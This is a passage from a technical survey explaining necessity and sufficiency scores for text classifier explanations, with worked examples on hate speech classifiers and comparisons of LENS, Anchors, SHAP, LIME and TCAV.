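SHAP also gives high weights to inputs that keep almost all or almost none of the original features. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) link inputs with few changes to necessity and inputs with many changes to sufficiency. SHAP combines the two kinds of evidence into one number, while Balkır and colleagues score them separately.

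For sufficiency, Balkır and colleagues also subtract a "baseline prediction" from the weighted average, because a classifier may flag some texts regardless of which original word remains in them. Suppose it flags 5% of ordinary harmless texts. A word with no influence would then score about 0.05 when it is the only original word left, and subtracting 0.05 would bring its score to about zero. In the example, the sufficiency of "women" would fall from 0.25 to 0.20.

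The paper does not define the baseline. Its reasoning about a single remaining word suggests that the baseline is the classifier's average output for texts with none of the original words. If so, subtracting it makes little difference when the classifier rarely flags harmless text, because the baseline is then close to 0. But when the paper illustrates the method with "I hate women", it gives sufficiency as a plain proportion with nothing subtracted. The calculation needed to reproduce the scores is in the published code, *necessity-sufficiency* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022).

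### Filling the blanks

The language model that fills the blanks is a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 generates text from left to right, so it normally can't use the words after a gap to fill it. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, solved this by rearranging the training texts. For example, they replaced "leftover pasta" and "lunch" in "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" with blanks and added the missing words at the end. The model then processes the text on both sides of every blank before it fills any of them.

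The infills can also vary in length, whereas BERT, another language model, can only fill a fixed number of places. Donahue and colleagues asked people to find the one machine-written sentence in a five-sentence story. People failed 45% of the time when the sentence came from the rearranged GPT-2 and 20% when it came from BERT, compared with 80% for random guessing.

Balkır and colleagues trained this model further on 130,430 texts from four collections built for research on abusive language. The texts included about 53,000 Twitter posts, 36,000 Wikipedia comments, 30,000 comments on news sites and 11,000 Reddit posts. All were labeled neutral, the opposite class to the "hateful" predictions that the scores are meant to explain.

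Suppose the model had also learned from hateful comments. To test whether "women" is sufficient, the experimenter keeps that word and blanks out the rest. The model might then write "I can't stand women", because its training data would include many hostile comments about women. A good classifier would flag the new text because of the hostile words the model had added, but the estimator would count this as evidence that "women" is sufficient.

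Necessity scores would be wrong too. After "I hate", the model might often fill the blank with another group of people, so the label would stay "hateful" and "women" would seem less necessary than it is.

Neutral training also helps separate the effects of words that tend to occur together. In the newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, "Posting" appeared almost only in the atheism class. Suppose a classifier relies on that word alone, and "Host" usually appears beside it. If the experimenter blanks out "Posting" but leaves "Host", a model trained on all the posts will often fill the blank with "Posting", and the label will not change. A model trained only on the posts about Christianity would rarely do so, which would reveal the importance of "Posting".

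An earlier method had a similar problem. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) scored each token by averaging over likely replacements from BERT, but BERT's first guess is often the original word. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that this happened for about 49%, 60% and 65% of words in three datasets. Putting the original word back cannot change the prediction, so predictable words get scores near zero even when the classifier depends on them.

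Training on neutral texts has the drawback of making a change of label more likely. A necessity score of 0.79 for "women" measures the effect of replacing the word with wording typical of harmless comments, not with another group's name.

An infill can also do more than remove a word. For a test sentence that called a group the dumbest people, one infill produced "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people." This removes the group's name but also adds a negation, and either change could alter the label.

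Balkır and colleagues report that most infills were inoffensive and varied, but their quality was mixed and tended to fall as the number of blanks rose. An advantage of the method is that users can read the altered texts and judge whether they are reasonable.

The approach also needs labelled examples of the opposite class. Balkır and colleagues explain only "hateful" or "abusive" predictions because, they argue, it is hard to say why a sentence such as "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech. Explaining "not hateful" predictions in the same way would require an infilling model trained on hateful texts. With more than two categories, there would be no single opposite class, so the experimenter would have to choose which class to treat as the opposite.

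### Where the estimate departs from the definition

The definition of necessity counts only texts that contain the target word and that the classifier flags, while the definition of sufficiency counts only texts that lack the word and that the classifier does not flag. The estimator does not check either condition, to save computation.

The omission raises the necessity scores of words that have no effect on the classification. Suppose "I" and "hate" both change and the text is no longer flagged. The estimator counts this toward the necessity of "I", even if changing "hate" alone would have removed the flag.

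The size of the error is easy to calculate for the strict classifier, which needs both "hate" and "women", and the trigger-happy one, which needs only one of them. Both ignore "I". We assume that the infills never contain "hate" or "women", that every subset of "I hate women" is equally common, and that no baseline is subtracted. The table compares the estimates with the scores obtained by applying the conditions and keeping the same weights.

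| Word and rule | Estimated necessity | Necessity with the condition | Estimated sufficiency | Sufficiency with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate", strict | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "hate", trigger-happy | 5/14 | 5/14 | 1 | 1 |
| "I", strict | 4/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I", trigger-happy | 1/7 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The estimates for "hate" are correct, but three of the four for "I" are too high. Under the strict rule, changing "I" alone has no effect, and that text has a weight of 1. The other three subsets that include "I" also include "hate" or "women", so changing any of them removes the flag. Their weights total 4/3 out of 7/3, which gives "I" a necessity of 4/7, or about 0.57. This is higher than the score for "hate" under the trigger-happy rule, about 0.36, even though "hate" affects that classifier and "I" affects neither classifier.

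Let q be the weighted share of texts in which the other changes are enough to remove the label, and let N be the necessity score with the condition. Without the condition, the estimate is N + q(1 − N), provided the label also stays off when the target word changes. A perfectly necessary word still scores 1, but a word with no influence scores q instead of 0, so the error is largest for the least important words.

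In this example, "hate" still scores higher than "I" on both measures under both rules. Comparing words in the same text is therefore safer than treating a score like 0.57 as the probability in the definition.

The sufficiency estimate has the same weakness as Mothilal and Tan's β, because it includes texts that would get the label without the target word. Balkır and colleagues argue that neutral infills reduce the problem by making it more likely that a text would be unflagged without the word. This works under the strict rule, where a text is flagged only if it contains both "hate" and "women", but not under the trigger-happy rule, where any text that still contains "women" is flagged however neutral the infills are. This is why "I" gets a sufficiency of 1/2.

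The experimenter could correct the score for "I" with a different baseline, by replacing "I" in the same texts and subtracting the share that the classifier still flags. That share would also be 1/2, so "I" would score 0. But the same correction would reduce the sufficiency of "hate" under the trigger-happy rule from 1 to 3/4, because the text with only "I" and "hate" replaced still contains "women" and stays flagged. The corrected score would also no longer be the probability in the definition.

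The conditions are easier to keep with tabular data. In their 2024 study of three medical datasets, Pawar and colleagues gave zero weight to every sample that did not meet the conditions. To do the same for text, an experimenter would need pairs of texts that differ only in the target word, and would have to classify both texts in each pair. Pairs made for one word would not work for another, so sharing altered texts would save much less work.

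### The cost of the scores

Balkır and colleagues aimed for about 100 altered texts per token for each of the two scores. They generated 66,120 texts for 120 test sentences, an average of 551 per sentence. If each text were used for only one score of one token, a six-token sentence would need 1,200.

Training the infilling model took about 2.5 hours on a graphics processor. Generating the altered texts then took about six hours on an ordinary four-core processor, or a third of a second per text. These texts do not depend on the classifier, so Balkır and colleagues could use the same set to compare six hate speech classifiers. Masking the chosen tokens instead of rewriting them is faster but gives different scores.

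A sample of 100 texts also limits the precision of a single score. If the true value is near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 0.1, and unequal weights make it slightly larger. Scores of 0.79 and 0.72 for two words in one sentence could therefore differ by chance. Averages over many sentences are more precise.

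## What the scores showed about hate speech classifiers

In 2022, Balkır and colleagues tested whether a word's scores in hateful sentences could predict a classifier's mistakes on other sentences. They trained six BERT classifiers, each with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Six classifiers and three hypotheses

Balkır and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of three collections of labelled posts, two from Twitter (Founta2018 and Davidson2017) and one from Reddit (Vidgen2021). The "hate" version learned to flag only attacks on people for belonging to a group, while the "abuse" version learned to flag abuse in general, including posts like "I will hurt you" that are not hate speech.

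The test sentences came from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 3,728 short English texts for checking 29 abilities of a hate speech classifier. Many of the texts come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which can be filled in with any of seven groups, so researchers can compare a classifier's results for different groups on otherwise identical sentences.

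Balkır and colleagues used three kinds of sentence:

- **Explicit hate:** 60 sentences about women and the same 60 about Muslims. The necessity and sufficiency scores of "women" and "Muslims" come from these.
- **Harmless mentions:** 45 neutral or kind sentences about each group, such as "I live with two Muslims".
- **Abuse with no protected target:** 65 sentences about objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"), 65 about individuals ("You make me sick") and 62 about groups such as artists or capitalists.

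They stated three hypotheses in advance:

1. The group's name will be less necessary for the abuse classifiers than for the hate classifiers, because abuse does not need a protected target.
2. A classifier for which the name is highly sufficient will wrongly flag many harmless mentions of the group.
3. A classifier for which the name is not very necessary will flag a lot of abuse that has no protected target.

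The table shows the average scores for each classifier and word, along with the share of harmless mentions that the classifier flagged. It includes SHAP and LIME scores, which Balkır and colleagues calculated for comparison. All the scores come from hateful sentences that the classifier correctly flagged.

| Classifier | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
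| Founta2018-hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Founta2018-abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Davidson2017-hate | women | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.021 | 0.02 |
| Davidson2017-abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Vidgen2021-hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| Vidgen2021-abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.045 | 0.42 |
| Founta2018-hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.78 |
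| Founta2018-abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Davidson2017-hate | Muslims | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.78 |
| Davidson2017-abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.22 |
| Vidgen2021-hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| Vidgen2021-abuse | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.96 |

### Hate labels and abuse labels

In five of the six comparisons, the group's name was less necessary for the abuse classifier, as expected. With Founta2018, for example, the necessity of "women" was 0.82 for the hate classifier and 0.54 for the abuse classifier.

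The exception was "women" with Davidson2017, where necessity was 0.58 for the hate classifier and 0.82 for the abuse classifier. Balkır and colleagues do not explain this result, but it may arise because the scores cover only sentences the classifier flagged. Röttger and colleagues also trained BERT on Davidson2017's hate labels. Their classifier correctly labeled only 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. If Davidson2017-hate had the same weakness, its scores for "women" come from the few sentences it flagged, perhaps because their wording was hostile enough to be flagged whatever the target.

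The SHAP score of 0.01 also suggests that "women" had almost no effect on this classifier. If so, much of the 0.58 may be an artefact of the estimator, which counts label changes that other words caused towards a word's score.

### When a group's name is enough

The results for Founta2018-hate show why two scores are useful. Both "women" and "Muslims" had high necessity scores (0.82 and 0.89), but sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". The classifier flagged 2% of the harmless sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims. It therefore treated "women" roughly as a good classifier should, but often flagged a sentence just because it contained "Muslims".

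The same contrast appears when one word in a sentence is changed. In "These women disgust me so much", "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and "disgust" 0.96, but their sufficiency was only 0.30 and 0.37. This is close to the strict rule, under which a text needs both a hostile word and a target to count as hate speech. When "Muslims" replaced "women", "Muslims" scored 1 on both measures, and no other word scored above 0.37 on either.

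Five of the six classifiers had a much higher sufficiency for "Muslims" than for "women", and all five flagged far more of the harmless sentences about Muslims than about women. The sixth, Davidson2017-abuse, had similar values for the two words, 0.43 for "women" and 0.41 for "Muslims". It flagged 31% of the harmless sentences about women and 22% of those about Muslims.

However, a sufficiency score does not estimate the false positive rate. For three classifiers, "women" had a sufficiency between 0.21 and 0.34, yet each flagged only one of the 45 harmless sentences. Many of the altered texts used to calculate the score still contain some of the original hateful words, which can trigger a flag on their own.

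### When the target hardly matters

Founta2018-abuse had the lowest necessity for both words, at 0.54 and 0.65. It also flagged the most abuse with no protected target, including 37% of the sentences about objects such as cauliflower. Vidgen2021-hate had the highest necessity for both words and flagged almost none of this abuse.

| Classifier | Abuse of other groups flagged | Abuse of individuals flagged | Abuse of objects flagged |
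|---|---|---|---|
| Founta2018-hate | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Founta2018-abuse | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Davidson2017-hate | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Davidson2017-abuse | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Vidgen2021-hate | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vidgen2021-abuse | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The extreme results fit the hypothesis, but not every flag in this table is a mistake. An abuse classifier that flags "You make me sick" is following its training labels. Only the flags on sentences about objects are clear errors for all six classifiers.

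This distinction weakens the result. Across the six classifiers, the rank correlation between necessity and the share of all 192 sentences flagged, calculated from the published tables, is −0.94 for "Muslims" and −0.70 for "women". A value of −1 would mean that the two measures rank the classifiers in exactly opposite orders. For the sentences about objects alone, the correlations shrink to −0.55 and −0.65, which is weak evidence from six classifiers.

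The Vidgen2021-abuse and Founta2018-hate classifiers both had a necessity score of 0.82 for "women", but Vidgen2021-abuse flagged 61% of the abuse aimed at individuals, while Founta2018-hate flagged only 15%. Vidgen2021-abuse flagged none of the abuse aimed at objects, so its flagging depended on the target being a person, but not on the target being a protected group. The necessity score can't distinguish between these two kinds of dependence because it averages over replacements of every kind.

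### SHAP and LIME on the same sentences

The word "Muslims" is the clearest example of why a single score is not enough. SHAP gave it nearly the same score for two of the abuse classifiers, 0.39 for Founta2018-abuse and 0.37 for Davidson2017-abuse. But the word's sufficiency was 0.82 for Founta2018-abuse, which flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and 0.41 for Davidson2017-abuse, which flagged 22%.

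LIME had a similar problem with "women", giving the word nearly the same score for two classifiers with opposite faults: 0.011 for Founta2018-abuse and 0.012 for Vidgen2021-hate. Founta2018-abuse rarely flagged harmless mentions of women but often flagged abuse with no protected target, while Vidgen2021-hate did the reverse. The SHAP scores for the two classifiers were far apart, at −0.07 and 0.89 respectively.

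Balkır and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate their argument, so a fairer test uses all 12 combinations of classifier and word. The table below gives the rank correlation between each score and the share of harmless mentions flagged. The paper does not report these correlations, which are calculated here from its published averages, with tied values sharing a rank.

| Score | All 12 combinations | "women" only | "Muslims" only |
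|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.89 |

Sufficiency does best overall, but SHAP does equally well for "women". LIME does almost as well as sufficiency for "Muslims", although its scores there are hard to interpret. For Davidson2017-hate, LIME gave "Muslims" a score of −0.002, as if the word were irrelevant, yet the classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences containing it. The 12 combinations are not independent, because each classifier appears twice.

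More basically, the 0.98 correlation is not very surprising, because estimating the sufficiency of "Muslims" means checking how often the classifier flags the word among neutral infills, which is already close to measuring false positives on harmless sentences about Muslims. The correlation is still good evidence that the machine-written texts work as intended. SHAP was at a disadvantage here because it tests the word only alongside the original words, including the hateful ones.

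A developer who already has a set of harmless test sentences can count the classifier's false positives on them. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of common attribution methods with a direct measure of unfairness, but did not include necessity and sufficiency scores. They measured unfairness by replacing the group named in a text with another group and recording how much the classifier's probability changed.

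Within a single classifier, the best attribution methods, including occlusion (a form of erasure), were good at finding the predictions that changed most. But no attribution method was consistently as good at identifying the fairest of several classifiers as measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased may also change its attributions, which would make scores from different models hard to compare. Balkır and colleagues also compared different models, so a direct test would be the natural alternative to their scores.

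### How far the results extend

The sentences used for scoring and those used to count errors come from the same test suite, and many are near copies of each other. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless sentences as minimal contrasts to hateful ones, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". These results don't show whether the scores would predict errors on longer, messier posts.

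The experiment also covers only English and two of HateCheck's seven groups. Other groups may give different results. When Röttger and colleagues trained BERT on Founta2018's hate labels, it classified 73.6% of the template sentences about Muslims correctly but only 37.1% of those about disabled people.

Balkır and colleagues trained each classifier once, so some of the differences between classifiers may be due to chance in training. The scores explain only positive predictions, so they can't show why a classifier missed a hateful sentence.

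### Newer classifiers

More recent audits, which measure errors directly rather than through necessity or sufficiency scores, suggest that some commercial systems have remained oversensitive to group names. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's moderation service labelled 385 as toxic. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in the category for gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. One text that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

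Prompted large language models seem to have a different balance of errors. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified 8% of HateCheck's neutral mentions of protected groups and 15% of the positive ones, but 62% of the abuse aimed at individuals and 59% of the abuse aimed at non-protected groups. These errors resemble those of a classifier for which a group's name is neither very sufficient nor very necessary.

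Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found a similar pattern in four newer language models. Each model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) above 0.95 on HateCheck. All four misclassified the same 26 texts, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or other non-protected targets.

Wang and Song also compared the same templates across all seven groups. Most of the apparent differences in false positives disappeared, but two models missed hate against women more often than identical hate against other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for one of them, Hy4 Preview, which classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful but labeled the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

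Replacing the name of one protected group with another is a kind of necessity test, but its ideal result is the opposite of the one in Balkır and colleagues' test. A good hate speech classifier should often change its label when any neutral wording can replace "women", but it should never do so when only the names of other protected groups can replace the word. A high necessity score can therefore be a strength or a flaw in the same classifier, depending on which replacements are allowed.

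### Concepts instead of words

A classifier may also rely too heavily on a concept that many different words can express. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) examines negative emotion, which is common in abusive posts but also appears when people describe being mistreated. For example, "They are oppressed" contains a negative word but is not abusive.

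They asked whether a classifier had learned to treat negative emotion as "globally sufficient" for abuse, meaning that it flags every text that expresses the emotion, not just variants of a single sentence.

The tests used three publicly available classifiers, Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval, each named after its training data and based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The first test used 140 hateful HateCheck sentences, such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting", and 140 that condemn such statements, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting". Both kinds mention the negative emotion, so a classifier has to use the context to tell them apart.

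Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated each classifier's accuracy at every possible threshold, the probability above which it flags a text. Their measure of false sufficiency is 1 minus the average of these accuracies, which is the area under the accuracy curve. Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50. A classifier that gave every sentence the same probability would also score 0.50, so TweetEval barely separated the two kinds of sentence.

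A classifier that flags everything gets the same score on this measure as one that flags nothing, since each classifies half of the sentences correctly. The distribution of probabilities shows which has happened. Here, all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds, which supports the conclusion that they relied too much on the emotion.

The second test needs no labelled sentences. It uses a method called TCAV, which looks for a concept inside the network:

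1. Collect short texts that express the concept, such as "[IDENTITY] are" followed by a word for disgust or anger, and a set of random texts.
2. Find the direction that separates the two sets in the classifier's internal representation.
3. Take ordinary tweets, move their representations slightly in that direction, and measure how the score for abuse changes.

TCAV usually measures the share of tweets whose score rises. Nejadgholi and colleagues also measured how much it rises, because a concept can have a consistent but small influence. The score rose for every tweet with both Jigsaw and TweetEval. The influence was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.04 for Jigsaw and 0.05 for Civil Comments. TweetEval therefore did worst on both tests.

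They then repeated the comparison with groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected, such as doctors and teachers, and with four separate emotions. The table lists false sufficiency first, then the size of the TCAV influence.

| Emotion | Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 and 0.05 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.36 and 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 and 0.02 | 0.28 and 0.05 | 0.36 and 0.17 |
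| Sadness | 0.19 and 0.02 | 0.14 and 0.03 | 0.35 and 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 and 0.01 | 0.22 and 0.05 | 0.35 and 0.13 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree, but they do so mostly on TweetEval. For every emotion, Civil Comments has a higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw but a smaller TCAV influence. The methods also disagree about disgust, which has the largest influence on Civil Comments and Jigsaw but the lowest false sufficiency. For anger, Civil Comments is almost as bad as TweetEval on the labelled sentences, but its TCAV influence is about an eighth as large.

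TCAV can therefore identify a classifier with a severe problem, but these results give little reason to trust it for finer comparisons. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against using its values as absolute scores. The method also requires access to the network's internal representations, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial moderation services that return only outputs.

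## Necessity and sufficiency of sets of words

A score for a single word can miss the effect of words in combination. "Good" usually makes a film review more favourable, but "not good" makes it less so. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a classifier that labelled "This movie is not bad" positive. LIME, their earlier method, gave "not" a positive weight in that prediction. The weight made sense there, but a reader who expected "not" to count towards a positive label in other reviews would be wrong about one containing "not good".

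Describing the combinations avoids this mistake. With this classifier, "not" and "bad" together almost guarantee a positive label, and "not" and "good" together almost guarantee a negative one.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Watson and colleagues define the sufficiency of a set of words, like that of a single word, as the share of texts containing the set that get the prediction. A set is sufficient if this share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it also reaches the threshold.

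A text can have several minimal sufficient sets. In the invented review "Boring and not good", "boring" might be enough for a negative label by itself, and "not" and "good" might be enough together. The second set is also minimal, because neither of its words is enough alone. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish sets that are minimal in this sense from the smallest sufficient set, which here is "boring". Someone who saw only the smallest set would not learn that "not" and "good" are also enough for a negative label.

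### How LENS finds the sets

LENS, the procedure that Watson and colleagues introduced, looks for all the minimal sufficient sets. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make altered versions of the text that keep some of the original words and replace the others.
2. List the possible sets of original words, with each set placed before any larger set that contains it.
3. Go through the list, skipping any set that contains one already accepted.
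4. For each remaining set, calculate the share of altered texts containing it that get the prediction. Accept the set if this share reaches the threshold.
5. Calculate the cumulative necessity of the accepted sets. This is the share of altered texts with the prediction that contain at least one of them.

If the altered texts are only a sample, step 4 uses a statistical test so that a set does not pass by luck alone. Watson and colleagues prove that LENS finds every minimal sufficient set and no others when it has the exact probabilities.

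Cumulative necessity measures how many of the ways of reaching a prediction the explanation covers. Suppose that 100 altered versions of "Boring and not good" get a negative label: 60 contain "boring", another 25 contain "not" and "good" but not "boring", and 15 are negative only because of their replacement words. Suppose also that "boring" has a sufficiency of 0.98, "not" and "good" together have a sufficiency of 0.85, and every other minimal set has a much lower sufficiency.

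With a threshold of 0.95, LENS returns only "boring", and the cumulative necessity is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, it returns both sets, and the cumulative necessity rises to 0.85. A higher threshold therefore gives more reliable sets but a less complete account of the prediction. Watson and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold according to how important it is to know about several routes to the prediction.

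### How Anchors searches

Anchors also searches for sufficient sets but reports only one. Ribeiro and colleagues call a set of words an anchor if at least 95% of the altered texts that keep those words also keep the label. They call this percentage precision, and Watson and colleagues prove that it is the same quantity as their own measure of sufficiency. If several sets qualify, Anchors picks the one with the highest coverage, the probability that a text contains the whole set.

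The search starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, and it runs the classifier more often on candidates that are hard to tell apart. This takes far fewer runs than testing every set, but the search can miss the best set, and its estimates of precision can be wrong.

The result also depends on how Anchors alters the text. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar words of the same grammatical type. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) examined the published code and found that, by default, it instead gave each word outside the candidate set a one-half chance of being replaced with "UNK", a token for unknown words.

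This default can remove a necessary word from the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that gives a positive label only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly reports both words. But if a review contains "very" several times, at least one copy will probably survive the random replacements. With "good" kept in place, the label stays positive unless every "very" disappears:

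- With four copies of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 0.94. This is below 0.95, so Anchors also includes "very".
- With five copies, the precision is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 0.97. "Good" now qualifies alone, and "very" drops out.

Lopardo and colleagues ran the published code 100 times on each kind of review, and "very" usually disappeared from the anchor when the review contained five copies of it, even though the classifier still needs the word. An anchor is therefore sufficient only among texts that keep, on average, half of the other original words.

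*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard for sufficiency. It represents each word as a list of numbers and defines a region of similar values around it. A set of words is sufficient only if the label stays the same however the other words' values change within their regions. The sets Anchors produced often failed this test, but the paper's method can extend them with the fewest extra words needed to pass.

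The stricter standard can also produce explanations that are too long to be useful. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest set was the entire review even when the regions were small.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 26 students with some training in machine learning and let them answer "I don't know." Students who saw one anchor for an income classifier made predictions for 43% of new cases, and all of those predictions were correct. Students who saw one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases, and 68% of those predictions were correct.

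The advantage was not consistent. In a task about people released from prison, both groups were about 98% correct after one explanation. After two explanations of the income classifier, LIME was slightly ahead, 90% to 87%. The study used tables of data and questions about images, so it did not test explanations of text classifiers.

### Two film reviews

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors on short film reviews, using a neural network that classified 87% of reviews correctly. They had removed common words such as "the", which left one review as "read book forget movie". The network labelled it positive, although the reviewer was advising people to skip the film.

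They chose "plate" as the replacement word because the network gave it a negative label. The network labeled "UNK" positive, so a text made entirely of "UNK" would have been positive too, and any set of original words could have looked sufficient.

LENS then found one minimal sufficient set: "read", "forget" and "movie". Replacing any one of these with "plate" made the label negative. The three words are therefore individually necessary and jointly sufficient, like "hate" and "women" under the strict rule. "Book" had no effect on the label.

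With a single replacement word, a four-word review has 16 versions, counting the original. LENS's result implies that only two of them are positive, the original and "read plate forget movie". Both contain the reported set, so its cumulative necessity is 1.

Anchors gave a different answer. The results table in the paper lists "read" and "movie", with a precision of 0.94, while the main text names "read" and "book". Neither pair contains "forget". The LENS results make it possible to calculate how each pair would do if "plate" replaced the other words:

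| Words kept | Versions that keep them | Positive versions | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "read", "forget", "movie" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "read", "movie" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "read", "book" | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The network and the review are the same, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.94 comes from the replacements. If Anchors used its default "UNK", which this network treats as positive, many altered texts would have stayed positive without "forget". Both answers are right about the texts they are based on, but "plate" is an arbitrary choice, and LENS's set might not hold with a different replacement.

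Another review, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", was correctly labelled negative. Here LENS replaced words with "UNK" and found that either "choose" or "even" alone was sufficient for that label. Anchors reported six of the seven words, with a precision of 0.95. The LENS explanation is much shorter, but the only evidence that "choose" is sufficient is one strange text in which "UNK" replaces every other word.

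The same review shows that adding words to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. When Watson and colleagues kept only "choose", the label stayed negative. But when they replaced only "even", the label became positive, although "choose" and five other original words were still there.

Watson and colleagues measured sufficiency directly on credit data and spam emails, comparing SHAP's highest-scoring features with the best LENS set of the same size. The LENS set was more sufficient at every size from one to nine features. This is unsurprising, because LENS, unlike SHAP, chooses sets for their sufficiency.

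In a test on 100 credit applicants, Anchors' sets fell below the 0.9 threshold 14% of the time, and LENS's never did. Anchors' default setting allows some failures, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter setting might eliminate the difference.

### Shapley values as averages of sufficiency

SHAP calculates a score for each word from the values of sets of words. To find the value of a set, it keeps the words in the set, replaces the others, and averages the classifier's output over the altered texts. If the output is 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the other label, this average is the share of altered texts that get the predicted label. Watson and colleagues prove that the value of a set is then its sufficiency. A word's SHAP score is the average amount by which adding the word to a set raises the set's sufficiency.

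This explains why SHAP gives "hate" the same score, 1/2, under the strict rule, which needs both "hate" and "women", and the trigger-happy rule, which needs either. If a removed word is simply absent, the sufficiency of each set is:

| Words kept | Strict classifier (AND) | Trigger-happy classifier (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "hate" | 0 | 1 |
| "women" | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each SHAP score of 1/2 is the average of a sufficiency value and a necessity value. The amount "hate" adds when it is included before "women" is its sufficiency alone. The amount it adds when included after "women" equals the amount lost by deleting it from the full text, which is a test of necessity. Under the strict rule, sufficiency is 0 and necessity is 1, and under the trigger-happy rule these values are reversed. Because the average is the same in both cases, a reader cannot tell from it which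 value was 0 and which was 1.

LENS reports one set containing both words if the rule requires both, and two sets of one word each if either word is enough.

### Optimising sufficiency and necessity together

LENS and Anchors choose sets for their sufficiency, so they can leave out words that also matter. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes choosing a set for both properties at once. It measures each property as a gap between two outputs, and smaller gaps are better:

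- **Sufficiency gap:** the difference between the output for the full input and the average output when only the set stays in place.
- **Necessity gap:** the difference between the average output when replacements fill the set's places and the average output when they fill every place. If this gap is small, the features outside the set say little about the prediction.

The method looks for the set, up to a chosen size, with the lowest value of

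w × sufficiency gap + (1 − w) × necessity gap

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the lowest value is 0.05 and w is 1/2, neither gap can be larger than 0.1.

For the strict and trigger-happy classifiers, with absence again as the replacement, the gaps are:

| Set | Classifier | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | Strict | 1 | 0 |
| "hate" | Trigger-happy | 0 | 1 |
| "hate" and "women" | Either | 0 | 0 |

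When necessity and sufficiency both count, the best set is "hate" and "women" under either rule. The combined objective therefore finds all the words that matter, but it doesn't show how they work together. Changing the weight given to each property does show this. If only sufficiency counts, one word is enough under the trigger-happy rule, but both are needed under the strict rule. If only necessity counts, the reverse is true.

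The objective is also related to Shapley values. If the chosen set and the rest of the input are the only two players in the game, then with equal weights, the set's Shapley value is at least the difference between the original output and the baseline output, minus the combined score. Lowering the score therefore raises this lower bound.

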